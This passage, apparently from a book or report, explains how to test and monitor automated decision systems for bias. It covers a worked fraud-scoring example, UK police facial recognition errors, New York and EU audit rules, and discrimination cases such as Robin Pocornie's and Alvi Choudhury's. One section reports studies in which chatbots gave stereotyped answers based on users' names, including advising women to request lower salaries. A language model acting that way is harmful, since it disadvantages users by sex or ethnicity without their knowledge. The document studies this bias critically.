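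Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models that judge call-centre staff from transcripts. They changed details such as the worker's name and had another model check that the meaning of the conversation had stayed the same. In one comparison, the change reversed 5.41% of verdicts, while rerunning the unchanged transcripts reversed 1.33%. In another, the change reversed 10.88%, which looks twice as bad, but rerunning the unchanged transcripts reversed 9.00%, so most of those reversals were probably random.

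If the model writes a report instead of answering yes or no, the wording will differ every time. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore compares behaviour that matters for the task. For a fraud report, that might be how often the model recommends stopping payments.

### Two endings for Ms B

The same flag, with the same score of 0.23, can lead to quite different conclusions.

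| Check | Ending 1 | Ending 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data or software | None found | None found |
| Score with two fewer house moves | 0.15, no flag | 0.22, still flagged |
| Flagged among 50 similar people in each group (not matched on moves) | 30 in group B, 14 in group A | 27 in group B, 26 in group A |
| Retrained models that flag her | 96 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Honest members of group B whose result changes with two fewer moves | 52 lose a flag, 14 gain one | 6 lose a flag, 3 gain one |

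In ending 1, the investigator also runs the altered record through the 100 retrained models, and only nine flag it. She finds that past investigators checked frequent movers more often, which made moving look like a sign of fraud in the records. A model trained without data on house moves catches just as much fraud, so the agency has no good reason to use that data. The causal models proposed by the agency's experts and Ms B's advisers all give the same result. The investigator can call this bias, because Ms B lost six weeks of payments due to a feature that worked against her group without justification.

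In ending 2, house moves barely matter. Group B's higher false positive rate comes from irregular earnings, and asking for payslips would have cleared almost nobody. The gap between the groups is real but has an adequate explanation. Ms B's flag is harder to defend, because nearly half of the models the agency could just as well have used would not have flagged her. Whether she lost her income therefore depended on which model the agency chose. She has a strong claim for a better procedure, and perhaps for compensation, but not on the grounds of bias against group B.

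### From findings to conclusions

Most real cases will be less tidy. If an agency has lost the original record or refuses to let anyone query its model, the missing tests should not count in its favour. One case can also support two conclusions, as when a data fault occurs mostly in one group.

| Findings | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Correcting the record or the software removes the flag. | Fault |
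| Changing the characteristic and what it causes removes the flag under every plausible causal model. Retrained models agree, the same feature wrongly flags others in the group, and the agency has no adequate justification for it. | Bias shown |
| The group has a higher error rate without adequate justification, and the person has the features that seem to cause it, but the individual tests are incomplete or depend on a disputed causal model. | Bias probable |
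| Changing the characteristic makes little difference, but equally accurate models, or repeated runs of the same model, disagree about the person. | Arbitrary |
| There is no fault, the flag survives both a change of characteristic and retraining, and similar people in other groups get the same result. | Not distinguishable from expected error |

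## Checking systems that are in use

The error rates of 10% and 12% at Ms B's agency come from one year's claimants, and her flag was examined only because she complained. The model continues to flag people after that year. A system that passed every test before release can become biased later, even if nobody changes it.

### What changes after release

Suppose a large employer near the agency closes, and many honest members of group B turn to seasonal work. The share of them with irregular earnings rises from half to 70%. The model still wrongly flags 8% of honest people with steady earnings and 16% of those with irregular earnings, so group B's false positive rate becomes

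0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 16% = 13.6%

Nothing has changed in group A, so the gap has grown from 2 points to 3.6.

Changing the threshold affects error rates more directly. If a manager lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10 to catch more fraud, the old error rates no longer apply. British police chiefs, for example, raised the threshold of their face search and reversed the decision a month later. The use of a flag can also change. If an agency starts stopping flagged people's payments instead of sending them a letter, the error rate stays the same, but the original reason for accepting it no longer holds.

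A software update can improve a system's average performance and still leave it serving some groups less well than others. Police forces have had the face search since 2014 and received a new algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. Officers were already acting on the new algorithm's results when these tests took place.

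### A monitoring routine

Monitoring means repeating the earlier tests on new cases, and it starts with a log. For every claimant, flagged or not, the agency stores everything it would need to rerun the case, what staff did next and the correct outcome once it is known. If the agency logs only flagged claimants, it can't sample the others to find cases the model missed.

Each month, staff draw a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. Reviewers who can't see the score or the flag establish the truth about each one. Analysts calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each group and compare them with limits the agency set in advance.

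Some useful limits can be set without knowing outcomes. The invented model flags 13.9% of claimants. If 10,000 claims arrive evenly over a year, about 833 arrive each month, and the monthly share of flags has a standard error of 1.2 points. Factories traditionally investigate a machine when a measurement is more than three standard errors from normal. For this model, the limits would be monthly shares of 10.3% and 17.5%. A share of 19% would show that something had changed, perhaps the claimants or a data feed, though the model might still be as accurate as before.

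When a figure crosses a limit, someone with the authority to suspend the model should investigate, starting with explanations that are easy to check, such as a redesigned form. The agency then records what that person found and did, even if they found no problem. Without this record, three managers might each dismiss one odd month, and no one would see that all three alarms concerned the same group.

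### Outcomes for flagged people only

Many agencies skip the unflagged cases because investigating people nobody suspects looks like a waste of money. They then learn the truth only about the people the model flagged. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose another 300 people commit fraud next year and avoid every sign the model uses to detect fraud, by sending their forms in on time and keeping the same address.

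| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Honest and flagged | 988 | 988 |
| Precision | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Fraudulent and missed | 100 | 400 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

An agency that reviews only flagged cases sees only the first three rows, which are identical in both years. If all 300 belong to group A, the model now misses 54% of that group's fraud and still misses only 20% of group B's, but the agency's records show no change in either group. If the agency treats unflagged people as honest when it retrains the model, the new version will also be trained to treat claims like the missed ones as safe.

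The false positive rate is affected much less, provided fraud is rare. If an agency assumed that all 1,692 unflagged people in group B were honest, it would calculate the group's false positive rate as 228 ÷ 1,920, or 11.9%, when the true figure is 12%. So Ms B's agency could have monitored the error that harmed her without investigating anyone new, though it can't measure missed fraud this way.

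The agency can estimate how many frauds the model missed by reviewing a random sample of this year's 8,612 unflagged cases. If it reviews 1,000 and finds 12 frauds, the estimate is about 103 missed frauds, with a 95% interval of roughly 53 to 180. That interval corresponds to a false negative rate of 12% to 31%. Only about 200 of the 1,000 people would belong to group B, and they would include two or three frauds, far too few to compare the groups.

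Sampling some cases more heavily makes the reviews go further. Suppose 500 of the unflagged claimants scored between 0.10 and 0.20, and 70 of them are fraudulent, while the other 8,112 scored lower and include 30 frauds. The agency reviews half of the first set and a tenth of the second, 1,061 cases in all, and finds 35 and 3 frauds. Each fraud from the first set stands for two, and each from the second stands for ten:

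35 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 100

The standard error of this estimate is about 18 frauds, compared with about 27 for the same number of reviews spread evenly. The agency could oversample group B in the same way. It must record each person's chance of selection, since the weights depend on it.

The check has to be mild because nearly everyone in such a sample is honest, and stopping a thousand people's payments to measure an error rate would do more harm than the model does.

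Random review doesn't work when the decision prevents the outcome, as it does when a bank refuses a loan or a court jails a defendant who might have returned for trial. A bank can lend to a small random share of the people it would normally turn down. Courts can hardly release people at random, but in 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described a method that uses the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a stricter one releases 800 of a similar 1,000, of whom 80 fail to return. An analyst removes the 100 defendants that the model rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 900. If only 68 of the remaining 800 failed to return, the model would have made better choices than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison requires similar caseloads, which random assignment of cases can ensure. It doesn't test the model on the 100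 people the lenient judge jailed.

### Late outcomes and missing characteristics

Some outcomes take months or years to appear, and those that appear first are not typical. An honest claimant who sends in her bank statements the same day will be cleared long before an investigator proves a complicated fraud. Of 100 people flagged in January, the agency might have closed 40 cases by the end of February and found 36 honest, or 90%. By July it might have closed all 100 and found 71 honest. If the agency compares January's flags with June's in July, when only the quicker June cases have closed, the model will seem to have become much worse. Comparing each month's cases at the same age, say six months after the flag, avoids this problem. Until then, the agency can rely on early signs such as each group's share of flags.

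Missing data on protected characteristics is harder to fix. An agency that doesn't know who belongs to group B can't calculate the group's error rate. It can ask claimants to state their group voluntarily, keep the answers from caseworkers and use them only for audits, but people who distrust the agency may decline. It can also survey a random sample, which costs more but gets a better response.

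Many American lenders and regulators have instead guessed race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose such a guess puts 1,900 honest claimants in group B, but only 80% of them belong there, and 5% of those it puts in group A actually belong to group B. The apparent false positive rates are then

guessed B: 0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × 10% = 11.6%

guessed A: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 12% = 10.1%

The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. An analyst who knows how accurate the guesses are can recover the original gap by dividing 1.5 by 0.75 (0.80 + 0.95 − 1). But the correction assumes that the model treats people whose group was guessed wrong like the rest of their real group. Members of group B with surnames common in group A may live in different places and hold different jobs, and the model may flag them less often. Checking the guesses against a small sample of people who stated their group would show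 whether the assumption is reasonable.

### Testing every month

An agency that tests a perfectly fair model on new data every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A Bonferroni correction can account for twelve planned tests, but monitoring has no planned end. Retesting all the data collected so far each month doesn't solve the problem either, because the chance of a false alarm reaches about 19% after ten tests and keeps rising.

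In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Ben Chugg, Santiago Cortes-Gomez, Bryan Wilder and Aaditya Ramdas offer a test that an auditor can check after every case, for as long as she likes. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the model flags honest people in group B more often than honest people in group A. Cases arrive in pairs, one from each group. Let b be 1 if the model flags the person from group B and 0 if it doesn't, and let a be the same for the person from group A. After each pair,

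new fortune = old fortune × [1 + stake × (b − a)]

With a stake of 0.1, the fortune grows by 10% when the model flags only the person from group B and shrinks by 10% when it flags only the person from group A. Otherwise the fortune stays the same. The gambler may change the stake as evidence accumulates, but must set it before seeing each pair.

If the model treats the groups alike, every bet is fair, and the gambler's average fortune stays at £1 however long the betting lasts. The chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above £1. The auditor raises the alarm at £20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5% over the whole life of the system, however often anyone checks.

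For Ms B's agency, with rates of 10% and 12%, the best stake is about 0.10, and the gambler's fortune would take an average of about 2,900 pairs to reach £20. A gambler who has to learn the right stake would need more pairs. Large gaps show up much sooner. With the 5.5% and 0.04% false positive rates from the British police searches, and a stake capped at one half, about 140 pairs would be enough.

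The method also allows for changes in the population and for samples that include some people more often than others, so it can be used with the weighted reviews described above. It is slow to detect a gap that appears after years of fair treatment, because the gambler may have lost most of the £1 by then. Dividing the £1 among several gamblers who start in different months reduces this delay without weakening the guarantee.

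### What complaints miss

Complaints are easy to collect and can expose faults that no sample would catch, such as a fact that the form has no box for, but they are a poor measure of how often a system goes wrong. Wilding reports that Alvi Choudhury learned that automated facial recognition had flagged him as a possible suspect only after he complained about his arrest. Thames Valley Police then told him that bias in the technology may have contributed. If he had accepted the arrest as an ordinary mistake, nobody would have counted it as a software error.

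People whom a model overlooks are even less likely to complain. A sick patient whom the American health model ranked too low would not have heard from the care programme, and she would not have received a refusal because she never applied. Monitoring based on complaints therefore over-represents wrong flags, especially those that someone noticed.

A lack of complaints does not show that a system works. British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from biased searches by November 2025, but a force can report only the cases it has connected to the software.

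### The police inspectorate's report

The British government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The Forensic Science Regulator was to help. The inspectorate's report, published on 11 November 2026, covers retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency, but not live cameras.

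Inspectors confirmed that the retrospective facial recognition (RFR) algorithm is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Their findings on human review are more troubling, because the Home Office and police chiefs had relied on it to protect people from this bias. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Some acted on possible matches without enough other checks, and in a small number of cases their reliance on the software led to inappropriate action. Officers also uploaded photographs that were blurred or contained several faces, which makes the results less reliable before any reviewer sees them.

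The reported findings include no estimate of how many people the bias affected, and "a small number of cases" does not provide one. Police records would be a weak basis for an estimate. Forces do not always log their searches, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software. If an officer questions someone because of an unrecorded search, an inspector who reads the file later cannot tell that software was involved.

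The same article gives a figure from the inspection that shows how much depends on missing outcomes. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Suppose the software found the right person in 99% of the searches where that person was in the database. If it suggested a wrong person in 5% of the other searches, about 3,900 searches in the year produced only wrong people. If it did so in half of them, the number was about 74,000. Both assumptions fit the 74%, because the share of searches for people who are in the database is unknown:

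- 73% in the database: 0.73 × 99% + 0.27 × 5% ≈ 74%
- 49% in the database: 0.49 × 99% + 0.51 × 50% ≈ 74%

Following up a few hundred randomly chosen searches until investigators knew who was in each photograph would narrow this range a great deal. The share of searches that returned a possible match was 56% before police chiefs briefly raised the threshold in 2024. The two figures may not count the same searches, but an alarm limit should catch a rise of that size.

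Police forces could test their reviewers too. A supervisor could add searches for volunteers known not to be in the database to the normal queue, and record how often the operator passes a wrong candidate to an investigator. With enough searches for each ethnic group, the force would know whether review narrows the gap between groups in the software's error rates. According to Bot Mutiny, Pete Fussey, the researcher who observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials, told The Guardian that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny.

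There has been little national oversight. The Home Office has admitted it was not monitoring how police forces used live facial recognition, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy and bias. Local Government Lawyer reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. A week before the inspectorate's report, the Home Office announced plans for an independent watchdog.

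### Local tests and laboratory tests

A police force can also find a problem itself. Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Researchers at the University of Cambridge had tested the force's cameras with volunteers. The system was more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other ethnic groups, and more likely to recognise men than women.

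This gap is unusual because nobody on the list was wrongly identified. If the list is accurate, the system worked well for Black people and less well for everyone else. But police would then catch a larger share of wanted Black people than of other wanted people, for reasons unrelated to what they had done. In the Metropolitan Police's test, by contrast, the system recognised Black women less often than everyone else. A force can't assume that another force's results apply to its own software, cameras and settings.

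The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, runs continuing tests of face recognition algorithms that allow products to be compared. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own large collections of photographs and publishes false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. Its 2019 report on 189 algorithms found false positive rates that often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The software has since become much better, but large gaps remain. According to Federation of American Scientists figures quoted by CaraComp, the best system available in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

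That ratio compares two groups at opposite ends of the results, so it is a poor measure of the typical gap. It also doesn't show how common errors are. If the rate for the men were 1 in 100,000, the rate for the women would be about 1 in 280, which might be tolerable for unlocking a phone but not for searching millions of custody photographs. NIST tests the algorithm alone, not how it handles blurred images from a particular street camera or how an officer uses the result.

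The choice of whom to scan can introduce bias that no test of the software will find. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom South Wales Police officers selected for face checks in 2025, but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny. Even if the software had the same false positive rate for everyone, people in these groups would then face more wrong matches per head. (The people officers meet on patrol may differ from the population, so the figures alone do not show that officers selected them unfairly.)

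An error rate also depends on its denominator. In a trial in Western Australia, police cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces, which led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 scans. If each arrest came from one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, about one alert in 15 was incorrect. A monitoring report should give both rates.

### Hiring audits in New York

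New York City requires regular audits of hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

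The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Like the four-fifths rule, the law doesn't require anyone to check whether rejected applicants could have done the job.

Few employers appear to publish audits or notices to candidates. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have been complying with the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to be covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. Employers with poor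 ratios have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios are probably better than those of the tools in general use.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The law relies on candidates to report violations, but a candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know that software rejected her.

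### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further, because its duties continue for as long as a system is in use. They apply to systems the act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. If Ms B's agency were in the EU, its model would probably count as high-risk. The act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it, so an agency that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

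The act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to work to prevent and reduce them. Providers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose if they strictly need it and protect it properly, which partly solves the problem of missing data on such characteristics. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs will shape its later training. The act sets no maximum error rate or gap between groups, so someone still has to choose these limits.

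After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The deployer must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks. Six months is short for an agency that learns outcomes late, so a careful agency would keep the logs longer.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as serious harm to health, property or the environment. Whether an error must be reported can therefore depend on whether it resulted from bias. If a feature that worked against group B without justification had caused Ms B's flag, the agency would probably have to report it as discrimination, but it might not have to if the flag fell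 within the expected error rate.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

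### Chatbots that know the user's name

These routines count yes-or-no predictions, but a chatbot writes a different answer each time, and most requests have no single right answer. Developers therefore look for differences between the answers that different people receive. They can use names to do this, because a chatbot with a memory often has the user's name, which may suggest sex or ethnicity.

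OpenAI published the largest such study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* by Tyna Eloundou, Alex Beutel and colleagues, in October 2024. The researchers took real requests to ChatGPT and generated answers to each one for users with different names. A second language model compared the answers and judged whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype, so the researchers did not have to read private conversations. Differences that arise by chance should contradict a stereotype about as often as they match it, so the researchers subtracted the contradicting cases from the matching ones before calculating a rate.

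An older model gave two users different answers to the same request for simple project ideas for "ECE". It interpreted the letters as early childhood education for a user named Jessica and as electrical and computer engineering for a user named William. Either interpretation is reasonable by itself, and only comparing the answers shows that the model's interpretation depended on the name.

The researchers found no overall difference in the quality of answers. Newer models gave answers that differed in a harmfully stereotyped way in about 0.1% of cases, and an older model did so in up to about 1% of cases in some areas. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, produced the most such cases. At a rate of 0.1%, a million conversations would include about 1,000 of them. The judging model agreed with human raters on sex more than 90% of the time and less often on race, so the racial results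 are less certain. The study covered English conversations and names common in the United States.

Differences in how a model responds to users are not always faults. In 2025 Siddhesh Pawar and colleagues, in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, found that language models infer a user's culture from a name and tailor their suggestions to it. A user with a Korean name who asks for dinner ideas may be glad to get Korean recipes, or may find the assumption tiresome. An error rate can't show which, because it depends on what that user wanted. The developer could let users see and change what the chatbot assumes about them.

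The result also depends heavily on the task. Another 2025 study, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, by Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues, gave language models a description of the user and varied details such as sex. These details had little effect on how well the models answered exam questions, but when the user asked what salary to request in a negotiation, the models often advised women to ask for less than men with the same qualifications. A developer who monitored only exam questions would have found almost no bias, and a woman who followed the salary advice would not have seen what the model told a man, so she could not have compared the two.

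## How complaints about single predictions have been decided

Ms B's agency could monitor its model for years without settling her complaint. She would need a court or an equality body to decide it. A complainant under discrimination law has to connect the error to a protected characteristic, so the law gives little help when a model was merely wrong about someone. A bank can refuse a customer who would have repaid, and an employer can reject the best applicant, without breaking that law.

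### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Neither requires intent. British law uses much the same definitions.

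The agency's model uses house moves rather than group membership, so Ms B's complaint would be about indirect discrimination, and the agency could try to justify the gap. If the model had used group membership as a feature, she could allege direct discrimination, and the agency could hardly defend itself by saying the feature made the model more accurate.

She would also have to show that the disadvantage is large enough to count. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, and the court did not find that difference considerable on its face. It added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. At Ms B's agency, 90% of honest people in group A and 88% of those in group B are not wrongly flagged, an even smaller gap. Her case would be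 stronger if she compared the shares who are wrongly flagged, 12% against 10%, and stronger still if she showed that the gap recurs every year.

### Who has to prove what

Under the directive, if the complainant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none.

The rule grew out of cases in which only the employer knew how it made its decisions. Danfoss, a Danish company, paid individual supplements under a system its staff could not understand, and women earned 6.85% less than men on average. In 1989 the Court of Justice held that the employer had to show that its system did not discriminate, because the women otherwise had no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. A person flagged by an unexplained model is in much the same position. But in 2012 the court held that a rejected job applicant has no right to see the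 employer's file on the person it hired, although the employer's refusal to disclose anything can count against it.

A 2017 UK Supreme Court case addressed when a group's disadvantage can support one person's claim. Home Office staff had to pass a test to qualify for promotion, and ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate for White candidates. Nobody knew why. The court held that candidates had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had personally suffered it by failing, but they did not have to explain the gap. The Home Office could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate had failed for some other reason, such as not preparing.

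This is much better for complainants than a rule based on the excess fraction. Under that rule, Ms B could show only that bias caused at least one-sixth of her group's wrong flags. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, she would need to show that the gap exists and that she was wrongly flagged. The agency would then have to justify the gap or prove that something unrelated to it, such as another claimant's earnings being recorded in her file, caused her flag.

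### What data protection law adds

Data protection law applies whether or not a protected characteristic is involved. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected. Ms B could use it to correct wrong earnings in her file, but it would help her much less against her score of 0.23, which is an estimate. The ICO advises organisations to record such outputs as statistically informed guesses, not facts. An agency that follows this advice can hold accurate data about Ms B and still wrongly suspect her of fraud. She could demand a correction if the agency recorded its suspicion as fact.

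The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, the person affected can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice explained in 2025 what that information has to include. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company that made the assessment had to describe intelligibly how it had used the customer's data, and that a complicated formula would not be adequate. The company might meet this requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual test. Ms B could use the right to learn that with three house moves her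 score would have been 0.15. But the right covers only her own data, so she could not use it to find out how often the model wrongly flags other people.

These rights weaken when a human takes part in making the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court narrowed this gap in protection by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A British act of 2025 relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions but kept the right to contest such decisions. Police work falls under separate data protection rules.

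### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body that assesses discrimination complaints, applied the divided burden of proof to software in Robin Pocornie's case. The Institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

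Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the pandemic moved exams online. Before students could see the questions, the program Proctorio checked the webcam image for a face. Pocornie repeatedly got the messages "face not found" and "room too dark". Several times the software shut her out during an exam and she had to log in again. She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face. She suspected that the software had trouble detecting her face because of her dark skin, and complained to the university.

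The university denied any discrimination. It had asked Proctorio's maker, which said that an outside study had found nothing wrong. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022), the university argued that an unstable internet connection was a better explanation. It also said that its login data did not show that the student had exceptional trouble compared with others.

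In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim decision in Pocornie's favour. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces the Institute's reasoning. Both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. EU case law allows complainants to rely on general evidence when they have no effective way to examine a program themselves, as was the case for Pocornie. Together these facts raised a presumption of discrimination, the first time a complainant had achieved this before the Institute in a case about an algorithm.

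The university's evidence did not yet rebut it. The outside study was not public, and the login data did not allow an adequate comparison between Pocornie and other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

In October 2023 the Institute decided that the university had done so. It found that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that her skin colour had not caused the problems she did have. According to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), she took longer to get through the check in one exam, and had to restart, because of "other things" such as a poor connection or her glasses. The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

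She won on another point. The Institute held that the university had discriminated by taking seven months to deal with her complaint, as the university's newspaper, Ad Valvas, reports in *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. Under Dutch equal treatment law, careless handling of a discrimination complaint can count as discrimination. The university apologised. Proctorio's maker later ended its contract with the university and, in Proctorio's *Our commitment to our principles*, cited the university's handling of the complaint.

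The Racism and Technology Center, which had supported Pocornie, said that the decision showed how hard it is to prove in law that an algorithm discriminates. At the Center's request, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom had examined the university's statistical report, written by one of the university's own professors. The group argued that the report did not show that the software was free of discrimination. In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the group also objected that the Institute had looked at Pocornie's case in isolation instead of examining how the software performed in general.

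The objection about isolation is partly an objection to the question the Institute had to decide, which was whether the university had discriminated against one student. A biased program can still fail for an unbiased reason. But comparing one student's record with everyone else's is a weak test for discrimination. Suppose the software failed in 5% of webcam checks for light-skinned students and 10% for dark-skinned students. Over eight checks, 94% of light-skinned students and 81% of dark-skinned students would have at most one failure. Most dark-skinned students would therefore have ordinary records, even though their checks failed twice as often.

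The alternative causes may also be related to skin colour. Proctorio's maker accepts in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that face detection depends on lighting. If the program needs more light to find a dark face, a failure attributed to "room too dark" could be an effect of skin colour. A better test would have been to photograph light-skinned and dark-skinned volunteers with the same glasses, webcam and lamp, and run the pictures through the version of Proctorio that Pocornie used. She could not have done this without the company's help.

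The Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software in advance, accepting that it had relied on the supplier's assurances under the pressure of the pandemic. The Court of Appeal for England and Wales had been stricter in 2020, in a challenge by the campaigner Ed Bridges that Wilding recounts. It held that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by never checking for itself whether its live facial recognition was biased by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove that the system was biased, and the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force.

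### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

In January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. Thames Valley Police had used facial recognition software to compare security camera footage with the national database of custody photographs, and the software had suggested him as a match. Officers held him for nearly ten hours. Choudhury told Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, that the burglar on film looked about 18 and had no beard. He says the officers who came to interview him knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect.

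Thames Valley Police wrote to the arrested man that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the force concluded that he had not experienced racial profiling, because officers had compared the images themselves before deciding to arrest him. Its spokesperson also denied that the arrest was unlawful.

Racial profiling usually means that an officer suspects someone because of race, which would be direct discrimination. Denying it does not answer a claim of indirect discrimination. In that claim, the neutral rule would be the practice of searching the database at a certain threshold and acting on the results. The force could try to justify that practice but would have to explain why a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias in 2024, was not good enough.

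Although an officer also looked at the pictures, the software was certainly one of the causes of the arrest, because without the match nobody in Milton Keynes would have had a reason to look at Choudhury's photograph. It is harder to say whether the software's bias was a cause. At one setting in the laboratory tests, the false positive rate was about a hundred times higher for Asian subjects than for White ones. If the police used a similar setting, and the rates carry over to real footage, a false match like his would probably not have occurred at the rate for White subjects. His age may also have mattered. His solicitor points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76.

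Review by officers can reduce wrongful arrests without reducing the relative disparity between ethnic groups. Suppose officers wrongly accept one in ten of the software's false suggestions, whatever the person's ethnicity. If the software's false suggestion rates are 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for White subjects, the error rates after review are 0.4% and 0.004%. Review removes nine in ten errors, but the ratio is still a hundred to one. To remove the disparity by review alone, officers would have to accept only one in a thousand false suggestions for Asian subjects while still accepting one in ten for White subjects.

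Officers may be worse at telling apart faces from some ethnic groups, since psychologists have long found that people have more trouble with groups they know less well. Gould argues that the officers noticed only a broad racial likeness. They also overlooked that Choudhury lived far away, had no convictions and had been photographed more than four years earlier. Gould represents one side, but those three facts were easy to check.

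In another case, an officer's judgement was more clearly at fault. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom its officers had arrested even though the software ranked him only 32nd in a list of possible matches. Whoever picked him from that list therefore contributed at least as much to the mistake as the software did.

The police could test the bias explanation in Choudhury's case fairly easily by repeating the search with the same footage at a higher threshold, and with the replacement algorithm, to see whether he still appears. Only they have the footage, the similarity score and the original settings. An officer told Choudhury there was no need to raise his case for wider learning because a review of facial recognition was already under way.

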